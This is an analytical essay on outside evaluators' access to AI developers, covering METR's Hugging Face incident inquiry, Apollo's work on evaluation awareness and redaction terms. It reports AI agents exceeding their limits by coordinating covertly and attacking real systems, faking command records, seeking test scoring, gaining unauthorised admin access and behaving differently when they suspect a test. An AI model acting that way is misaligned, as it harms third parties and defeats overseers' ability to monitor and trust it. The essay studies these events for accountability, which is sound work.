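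With the extra access, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with significant uncertainty. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. According to thezvi, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evaluators seem to have changed their minds because of the data.

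None of this proves the September system card wrong. The card was about a doubling attributable to AI, while METR found a doubling from all causes, mostly AI, in October. But METR could now take up the question of thresholds, which it had left aside in September. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same data and on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could hardly have reached a finding like that from ten days of API access, however smoothly they had gone.

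This depended so much on two people that it is hard to say how well it would work elsewhere. With less informed or less willing employees, the same contract could have produced a much thinner report. Anthropic also wanted the study. McCandlish wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Staff may be slower to find time for an evaluator whose conclusions they expect to dislike.

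### When models can tell that they are being tested

A fixed grant of access can also become less useful while the developer still honours it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that this is happening to black-box tests because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

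Apollo, working with OpenAI, edited the written reasoning of the model o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So the model's belief about whether it was being tested affected its behavior, at least in these scenarios. Evaluators can't run this experiment with ordinary black-box access, because they need to edit the model's reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version.

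Access to a model's written reasoning isn't enough either, because evaluation awareness doesn't always appear there. Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%. An evaluator with only the written reasoning would have found evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8%.

Apollo Research therefore asks for raw chains of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to activations. It also wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent of any method a company has for suppressing a model's awareness of tests. Even the access OpenAI gave METR to GPT-5.6 Sol falls short of this standard, though it would have looked remarkably open three years earlier. METR's list of what OpenAI provided includes the raw reasoning and the railfree version but neither fine-tuning nor activations.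 METR also noticed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment.

Apollo tests models for deception, so it has an interest in wider access, and much of its evidence comes from the developers themselves. The proposed methods may also solve only part of the problem. Suppressing a model's awareness of a test may disturb it in other ways, so the intervention itself could cause some of the extra misbehaviour. When Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it found only some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Still, if a company's own staff need to look inside a model before they trust its test results, outsiders who can't look have weaker evidence, whatever their contract promised.

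One of Apollo's proposals, access parity, would keep an agreement from becoming outdated. Outside evaluators would receive the same kinds of access that the company's internal evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Their access would then expand as the company's own methods improve, without anyone having to renegotiate a list. But a company that does little internal testing would not have to give outsiders much access.

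### Telling withholding from muddle

When agreed access is late or missing, the cause might be deliberate withholding, haste, disorganisation or a real security limit. These can look the same to the evaluator, and most developers will give the explanation that reflects best on them, but each cause leaves different evidence.

A rushed launch should leave the company's own staff with less testing time too. If the internal safety team and the outside evaluators both got the final model only four days before launch, the schedule was probably to blame. If the internal team had it for three weeks, someone chose to give the outsiders less time, perhaps for a good reason. In the Gemini dispute, it would help to know when Google's own testers had a version close to the final one, and whether anyone at the company had proposed sending it to the institute then. Neither Google's reply nor the parliamentarians'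 letter settles this.

If a company loses records through disorganisation, embarrassing ones should be no more likely to go missing than others. Suppose a company has 40 incident reports and an evaluator discovers that it never received eight of them, all among the ten most serious. Chance is a poor explanation, because random loss would produce that pattern less than once in a million times. This doesn't prove bad faith, since companies often keep reports of serious incidents in a restricted system, and an employee who compiled the files from the ordinary one would have missed them innocently. The evaluator also can't make this comparison without finding the missing records, or at least a list of their titles.

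A company's response to a complaint also helps show whether a gap was deliberate. A muddled company can usually fix a gap within days of hearing about it, and OpenAI did supply fuller records in the Hugging Face inquiry. But a company that had been hiding something might do the same once caught, so a quick fix is only moderate evidence of innocence. Repeated gaps of the same kind, fixed only after complaints, would count against the company even if each had an innocent explanation.

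A real security limit should be fairly predictable, so the company can name the restricted category before the work starts and apply it to harmless records as well as damaging ones. The company should also be open to safer ways of showing the material, such as a supervised reading room. If it rejects every one that an evaluator offers, security is probably not its only reason. By these standards, Anthropic's conduct in the acceleration study looks reasonable. It deliberately withheld some items, and METR knew that it had done so and why. But METR never saw the items, so it could not judge whether they were as sensitive as Anthropic believed.

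Most of this evidence would be easy to collect. An evaluator could log the date of each request, the date and content of the answer, any reason for a refusal, and the days lost to outages. It could also ask when the internal team received the same material. Publishing the totals would reveal almost nothing about the model. After several evaluations, the logs would show whether a company is slow with everyone or only when the questions are awkward, though they would omit any records the evaluator didn't know to request.

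## The Hugging Face investigation, step by step

An appendix to METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in comes close to such a log. It records when the investigators asked OpenAI for data, what OpenAI answered and when the data arrived. Few outside investigations of an AI company have left a record this detailed. With it, we can follow the investigation from the signed terms to publication and see how much of the access came from the agreement.

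In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

### The terms of 29 July

On 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own proposal for how such an investigation should work. As The Decoder summarises it, AI companies would systematically log incidents in which their agents misbehaved and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would try to find the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

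The agreement covered part of that plan. METR lists seven questions that the team could try to answer:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
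6. Did different instances of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions have close equivalents in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is reasonable but is also the most likely of the seven to shift some of the blame away from the models. The answer to it was at least partly yes. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

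The team would not examine three topics from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and what might correct it. METR could therefore study the agents' motives but not where those motives came from, although knowing their origin would probably be more useful for preventing another incident. The two sides also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

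OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. On 26 June a model first gained administrator access to an internal server that agents were using to pass messages, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. These dates are sensible for a study of that attack, but they leave out a good deal of what OpenAI's agents did before and after it. The agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Between 13 and 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to a passage from OpenAI's report quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

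Platformer also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pointed out that the public evidence does not rule out something worse after 12 July. The agents might have set up unauthorised copies of themselves inside OpenAI, or even copied their own weights out of the company. Patel doubted that either had happened, but an investigation that stopped at 13 July could not settle whether they did. That question is arguably more important than any of the seven.

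The agreed scope covered eighteen days, but nearly all of the data came from the last seven. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the server with a new one, which it said erased all the earlier messages. METR saw only one transcript from before then, and OpenAI assured METR that it was missing no critical steps.

METR worked unpaid, and OpenAI's right to redact did not cover the broad scope and terms of the engagement. Without that exception, METR might not have been able to tell the public about any of these limits. The report also opens with a statement on whether undisclosed redactions removed anything important.

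### Two days become six

The team started work at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. OpenAI had selected the transcripts. When the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the final day, the full record of about 1.2 million board entries.

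The investigation could have ended there without OpenAI breaking any of the terms METR describes. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it knew too little about how OpenAI had compiled the datasets or how complete they were. It had also had very little time with the board entries.

OpenAI sent comments on 2 August and invited the team back. The next night METR sent a detailed proposal for broader data, but called it optional and offered to continue with the existing records if the report could describe their gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that reconstructing everything would take much more time. The second visit, on 5 and 6 August, therefore gave the investigators more time and better explanations, but essentially the same transcripts.

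On 12 August OpenAI told METR that it had collected a more complete set of transcripts. When the team returned on 15 and 16 August, it received about 1,200, some of which it already had. The table shows how the material grew. Tokens are the chunks of text a language model reads, and the limit is how many tokens the team's AI tools could process each minute.

| Visit | Transcripts | Token limit per minute | Estimated coverage |
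|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | 40 million | Not yet measured |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | 180 million | Roughly 30% of attack-related activity |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | A bit over 90% of message-board activity |

The extra visits changed the findings. After the second, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With nearly all the transcripts, it could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so work out the history of their large joint projects. On the third visit, it also discovered that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had faked the records of some of their commands. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The answers to at least two of the seven questions, on concealment and collaboration, depended heavily on data and time that the original plan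 did not include.

### Measuring what was missing

Evaluators often suspect that they have only part of the record. METR could estimate how much it had by comparing the transcripts it received with the message board, which recorded the agents' posts whether or not OpenAI had supplied their transcripts.

On the second visit, METR checked whether the transcripts were complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding fragments of files, and judged from the surrounding context that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. An AI agent then searched the roughly 285 transcripts for the moment at which an agent had written each of those messages. The search found three, but it should have found nearly all of them if the transcripts had been complete.

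Three traceable messages out of 15 is 20%, but such a small sample gives only a rough estimate of METR's coverage. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. METR could therefore say with some confidence that it had a minority of the relevant activity, but not whether it had a tenth or nearly half.

The search could also miss messages that were in the transcripts. OpenAI later looked more carefully and traced six of the same 15 messages (40%, with an interval from about 16% to 68%). The dataset was still inadequate. If the transcripts had covered 90% of attack-related messages, a sample of 15 would produce six or fewer matches only about three times in a million.

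OpenAI then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those, with a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. Allowing for messages the search had missed, OpenAI estimated coverage at roughly 30%, well within METR's wide first interval.

On the third visit, METR drew a new sample of 100 messages, this time on any subject, and checked them against the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. For 93 of them, it found the exact action in which an agent wrote the message. For six more, it identified an agent in the set as the author but couldn't find the moment of writing, often because part of that agent's transcript was missing. (The rows in METR's results table add up to 101, so one entry must be off by one, which hardly affects the conclusion.) Tracing 99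 of 100 gives an interval of about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of messages whose authors were in the set, and the interval for the share that METR could locate exactly is about 86% to 97%. METR therefore concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and recorded a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

The check counts messages, so a set could score 99% and still lack many agents that posted only once or twice. It also can't detect agents that communicated outside the board, and METR found evidence that a small minority of the communication happened there. The board record came from OpenAI, which copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete entries. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so to any important extent, but could not rule it out.

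Still, the measurement gave METR a much better argument. On 3 August it could say only that it might be missing things, and OpenAI could reasonably answer that gathering more data would take too long. By 7 August METR had a finding that OpenAI could check against its own data, and OpenAI got much the same result. OpenAI also knew that unless it shared more data, the report would tell readers that the investigators had seen only a minority of the activity. We can't be certain this changed anyone's mind, since OpenAI may just have had more time by mid-August. But OpenAI sent METR the 30% figure on the same day it invited METR to see more data.

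METR's request also became more specific. On 13 August it asked for the data and information it would need to verify completeness, and OpenAI agreed the next day to provide most of it. OpenAI had assembled the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, so someone had to decide in advance what mattered. An agent that had organised others without touching Hugging Face itself could easily have been left out. The new transcripts came from a simple search for every agent in the test that had come across the main message board between 7 and 13 July. An outsider can judge whether a rule like that makes sense without trusting whoever ran the search.

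### Help that the plan did not include

OpenAI's most important contribution was probably the second and third invitations, but much of the useful help was more mundane, such as raising the token limits. METR's AI tools had to read transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, one pass through 1,300 transcripts would take 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly three hours at the original limit. METR ran twelve such searches, which would have taken more than 32 hours of a two-day visit at that limit and a little over three hours at the final one.

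The material to be analysed was a cyberattack, so OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks caused trouble at first. OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, which METR calls crucial to its work. A team with the same transcripts but an ordinary account might have spent much of its first visit dealing with blocked requests.

The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR instead worked from moments when an agent happened to see the current time and estimated the times in between. OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Those 20 times can't have taken long to find, and they allowed METR to put events across more than a thousand transcripts in order with reasonable confidence.

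The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, about eight of them on the first visit. The researchers explained what the records contained and how OpenAI had selected them. METR describes them as forthcoming, although they were busy with OpenAI's own investigation at the time. A contract can require interviews, but it would be hard to write a clause that guaranteed forthcoming answers. An unhelpful employee could sit through an interview without volunteering that the dataset is missing most of the agents.

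By the third visit, the investigators had almost all the relevant transcripts but, even with more help, too little time to study them. METR did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of its searches, including those on large joint projects and on how agents organised themselves into teams.

### What METR could not reach

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". METR could read what this model had done but could not run it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company makes obvious sense for safety. Apollo's proposed rule of access parity would not have helped METR, since neither insiders nor outsiders could use the model.

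Anthropic's study of its own incidents shows why this mattered. In those incidents, also during cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems on the internet. Anthropic wrote on 30 July that the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation, because they repeatedly said so in their written reasoning. It later reran one of them, Claude Mythos 5, from chosen points in the transcript after editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

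METR could not run that experiment on the main model in the OpenAI incident, so its account of the agents' motives rests mostly on what the agents wrote. The same kind of evidence had misled Anthropic. METR had many more agents to compare, which helps, but more transcripts can't show what an agent would have done if the facts had been different.

The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to ask for each dataset, which an OpenAI employee would then produce, so they had to take OpenAI's word on several matters, including whether anyone had redacted the transcripts. METR noticed no sign of redaction, but a team with its own access to the storage system could have checked. It could also have run the broader search for transcripts on its first evening.

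Working on OpenAI's premises created smaller difficulties. After the first visit, the team had to wait until the morning of 1 August for OpenAI to send them their own partly written draft and notes. They wrote much of the report elsewhere, without the data at hand. METR explains in a footnote that it isn't sure which agent gave another its assignment, because the team was off the premises when they added the story. In the methods appendix, METR lists some early searches and says there were others "we no longer recall".

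The team's reliance on AI is a more serious weakness. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, and instances of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of this work by hand or repeated it with another company's model.

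### Was the inquiry independent?

Some readers thought these terms ruled out a truly independent inquiry. OpenAI had set the dates, accepted only some of the questions, assembled the data and kept the power to redact. If it disliked the result, it could decline to invite METR next time. Meanwhile, it would get good publicity for letting outsiders in.

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day, 26 August, and Forlini (2026) introduced them together in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* as the work of OpenAI and "two independent research firms". METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was out of scope, but a reader might well assume that the outsiders had checked OpenAI's account. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

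METR had already addressed part of the criticism in a footnote to its report. The team knew that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and METR acknowledges that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its substantive claims and considers the exercise a strong precedent. The admission is candid but rather uncomfortable, because readers can't tell which passages this concern changed.

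But OpenAI probably did not get the report it would have written for itself. METR told the public that agents had faked records, and that only three to six considered alerting a human but none did. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, later wrote in a Substack post quoted by Platformer that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". OpenAI's terms evidently did not stop her from publishing such an alarming opinion.

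The critics have a stronger case that METR's questions were restricted than that its answers were compromised. METR seems to have reached its own conclusions about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. But it was not as free to investigate why OpenAI's training had produced such agents, whether the company's safeguards were adequate, or what happened in the following week. Platformer notes that OpenAI had no obligation to let outsiders in, so the realistic alternative may have been no METR investigation. That is a good reason for METR to have accepted the terms, but it doesn't make them adequate for judging how OpenAI handled the incident.

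### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August. In September it announced that it had signed an agreement. The terms Anthropic describes are considerably broader than OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time first agreed | Two days on the premises | Eight weeks |
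| More time | At OpenAI's invitation | By mutual agreement |
| Period | Dates set by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the incident window |
| Staff | Nine researchers, at METR's request | Employees may share confidential information |
| Size of the incidents | About 1,200 agents | Seven runs, each by a single agent |

The difference in time looks even larger given the amount of material to review, shown in the last row. METR will have eight weeks for incidents involving seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At OpenAI it had six days for more than a thousand transcripts. Access to transcripts from outside the incident window also lets METR look for a broader pattern, one of the topics the OpenAI agreement excluded.

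The wording still leaves Anthropic some control. The company intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but extensions are "by mutual agreement", so Anthropic can refuse one. Its summary of the agreement covers access and time but not who can redact the findings. The inquiry also covers only the four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. The agreement apparently excludes a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, although Anthropic had discussed both sets of events when it announced its plan for a review.

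Preparing for METR's investigation led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident before the investigation formally began. In July, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

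Anthropic was probably not hiding the fourth incident, since it found and disclosed the case itself. Like OpenAI, it had relied on a quick search that left out relevant records, and discovered the gap only when it had to prepare data for someone else. An evaluator who receives a set of files should therefore ask how the company searched for them, even when everyone is being helpful.

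## Who decides what is published

An evaluator with excellent access to a developer can still end up telling the public very little. Developers usually keep at least one of four powers over a report: correcting its facts, redacting parts of it, refusing to approve it, or withdrawing from the assessment before publication. A company that gives up one of these powers may keep another with much the same effect.

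### Four powers over a report

Hardly anyone objects to letting a developer correct facts in a draft report, because its staff know their own systems better than outside evaluators do, and errors mislead readers. But developers' comments rarely stop at facts. Reuters reported in October 2026 that after OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, the investigators also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. If an evaluator agrees to move its worst finding from the first page to the ninth, every sentence may still be true, but far fewer people will read that finding.

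Redaction removes specified information but usually leaves the conclusion in place. Readers then know what the evaluator thinks but not why, so they can't check the reasoning or use the evidence to answer their own questions. They lose much more when the argument depended on the missing passage than when the passage was only an illustration.

Approval rights probably affect reports mostly before the company sees a draft. An evaluator who knows the company can block the whole report can guess which paragraph might provoke a refusal and soften it before sending the draft. We should therefore expect few vetoes even if the power has a large effect.

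A company that withdraws from an assessment early does not appear in the published record. If it can withdraw silently, nobody outside knows there was an assessment to ask about.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried to do without approval rights in its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 such agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

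METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about the industry as a whole. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, but no company had the right to stop the report. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed approval for certain evaluation reports.

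The companies settled which facts METR could use before they saw the public report. This gives the report's conclusions some protection, because the companies couldn't easily withhold a fact to undermine a particular sentence. But they had already read their private reports and could presumably guess the public report's argument.

METR acknowledges that companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It noted redactions explicitly only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with companies,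 and it stands by its conclusions.

Dropping a claim you can't defend is good practice, provided you would also drop a flattering claim with equally weak support. Avoiding comparisons seems more harmful, because someone deciding which of the four companies to work for, buy from or regulate most closely would want to know which had the weakest safeguards. METR had unusually good evidence on this and chose not to draw attention to it. METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

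### What a silent exit does to the record

The largest concession allowed a company to leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could still leave after METR had prepared the private reports, so it could learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

A hypothetical example shows how much silent withdrawals could mislead the public. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten developers, two of which have serious problems. The other eight always stay, but each of those two has a 50% chance of leaving silently. On average, one of them leaves, and one of the nine published reports shows serious problems. Readers would then think that about 11% of developers had serious problems, when the true figure is 20%. If the two decide independently, there is also a one-in-four chance that both leave and the public sees only eight clean reports.

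The published reports are distorted because developers with problems leave more often than sound ones. If all ten left half the time for unrelated reasons, such as a busy launch, the public could expect five reports, including one bad case. That proportion would be right, although it would rest on less evidence. Someone who has only the published reports can't tell whether the exits were related to developers' problems.

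Publishing the number of companies that started would solve much of this problem. If readers in the example knew that ten developers had started and one had left, they could infer that either one or two of the ten had serious problems. The evaluator would not have to name the developer that left, though people might guess it because there are so few leading developers. METR's confidentiality policy hinders even this disclosure because, as METR explained in February 2026, it covers METR's relationships with AI companies as well as the companies' secrets. So few METR researchers are allowed to know which developer is involved that an exit might go largely unnoticed even inside METR.

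The option to back out quietly may still have been worth offering, because the pilot had no established template and some companies might have refused to join without it. The public learned more from a report on four companies than it would have from no report. This defence will be weaker for the similar exercise METR tentatively plans for late 2026, because the companies now know what the process involves.

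### What a redaction summary statement can tell a reader

The *Frontier Risk Report* opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR reports whether undisclosed redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. METR wrote that they had not, except where the text explicitly noted otherwise.

The notice is useful because it comes from someone who has seen both versions. It also gives a company a reason to redact sparingly, since the evaluator can attach a warning to a report that has lost too much. But METR decides what counts as important, and it calls this a subjective judgement. During the pilot, companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not qualify the statement to reflect those removals. Cuts that are unimportant individually could together make a finding much less vivid.

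The statement also covers only what companies had METR remove, not records METR never received, claims METR left out on its own judgement, or a company that exited silently.

A list of redactions lets readers question what was left out. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that it had removed details and specific language about an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. A researcher who thinks the reasoning extracts might matter knows from the list that more of them exist and can ask for them.

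METR's statement for its November 2026 study of Anthropic was much less reassuring, because the company had redacted most of the best evidence. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it said that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they conceal. It therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR told readers that the report is not transparent about its evidence, and that they must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this serious. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the statement in German.

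The November statement makes METR's favorable statements more credible because it shows that METR will publish an unfavorable one. METR could publish it only because its terms allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, the same report could have appeared with the same gaps and no warning to readers.

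### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

A contract can also keep the public from learning about the relationship behind an evaluation, which a notice about redacted findings would not reveal. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. That same day, the public learned that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

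An agreement barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's funding for its math benchmark until OpenAI announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to a revised version of its paper. The mathematicians who worked on the benchmark reportedly had not known about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

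OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before its announcement, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the organization had kept a separate set of problems private for independent testing, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, described that set as still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself.

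For several weeks, people judged FrontierMath as an independent test without knowing that OpenAI, whose models it would measure, had paid for it. The agreement also tied disclosure to OpenAI's product announcement, when a record score was most useful for marketing and readers had the least time to ask questions. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open from the start, particularly with the mathematicians. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the score may well have been right.

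An evaluator can refuse any confidentiality clause that would stop it from disclosing who paid, what the payer received, or that the agreement exists. OpenAI accepted part of this condition when it let the Hugging Face investigators disclose their terms.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them with access to unpublished material. The 2026 reviews are a rare chance to see whether that material would change an informed reader's mind.

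METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, along with a draft of Anthropic's own stress-testing review. METR asked about the nature and scope of the cuts and whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound. It also asked whether the cuts reasonably balanced Anthropic's interests with the public's and were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

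Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR largely accepted them. It thought the public safety label should also mention operational security, and that Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

Much of the unpublished evidence was never in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not review whether each answer should have been published. METR withdrew three criticisms because Anthropic supplied information that the report lacked. But Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention, and said that the model probably performs worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly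 less worried about that ability and slightly more suspicious that the report's other experiments had undetected problems.

METR's questions and draft review also led Anthropic to revise the report, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. Correction ought to work this way, but someone who read only the second review would think better of Anthropic's original report than it deserved. METR recommended the first review to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

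Anthropic had a general right to veto the March review but did not use it. The only redaction was a rephrasing of one minor point about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked publication. This veto was therefore probably less dangerous than the option of a silent exit in the pilot.

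METR's publication terms varied considerably within one year. The last row of the table is based on thezvi's summary of what METR could disclose in November.

| Assessment | What companies could redact | Veto over publication | What METR could tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the sabotage report, March | Sensitive information | Yes | That the review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
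| *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March | Any non-public information about themselves | No | Whether redactions mattered to its conclusions, but not that a company had left |
| Study of AI acceleration, November | Any non-public information | No veto over the overall conclusions | Its level of access, and whether findings depended on redacted evidence |

The May review shows that an outsider's agreement with a company tells readers little on its own. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. But METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model was automating any key field. Among other problems with the report, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey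 as a negative one. If Anthropic had been allowed to cut the review down to its conclusion, and had done so, the public would have seen METR's endorsement but not its criticism that the report did not prove its case.

METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one in October on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one in November on automated research. For the November review, METR read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reports. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, slightly above the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's figure,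 so the public had not been badly misled on this measure.

Readers lost more from the cuts to METR's separate study of the acceleration. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the redactions limited its ability to publish more detailed estimates. METR also had to replace its detailed description of the data it had received with a summary. thezvi notes that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times, so outside experts would have had the most reason to check that part.

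Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argues that publishing exactly what is causing the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that concern METR. The information is also commercially sensitive, and Anthropic is still assessing the pros and cons.

The safety argument is plausible, because any rival would like to know which methods speed up AI research most. It also conveniently supports the same redactions that Anthropic would want for commercial reasons. Even if it justifies not publishing the evidence, a few more people might still be able to see it in confidence. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to put it together. This would make a second group of experts especially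 valuable. Anthropic could show them the full report under the same kind of confidentiality agreement, or show it to government officials. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena it.

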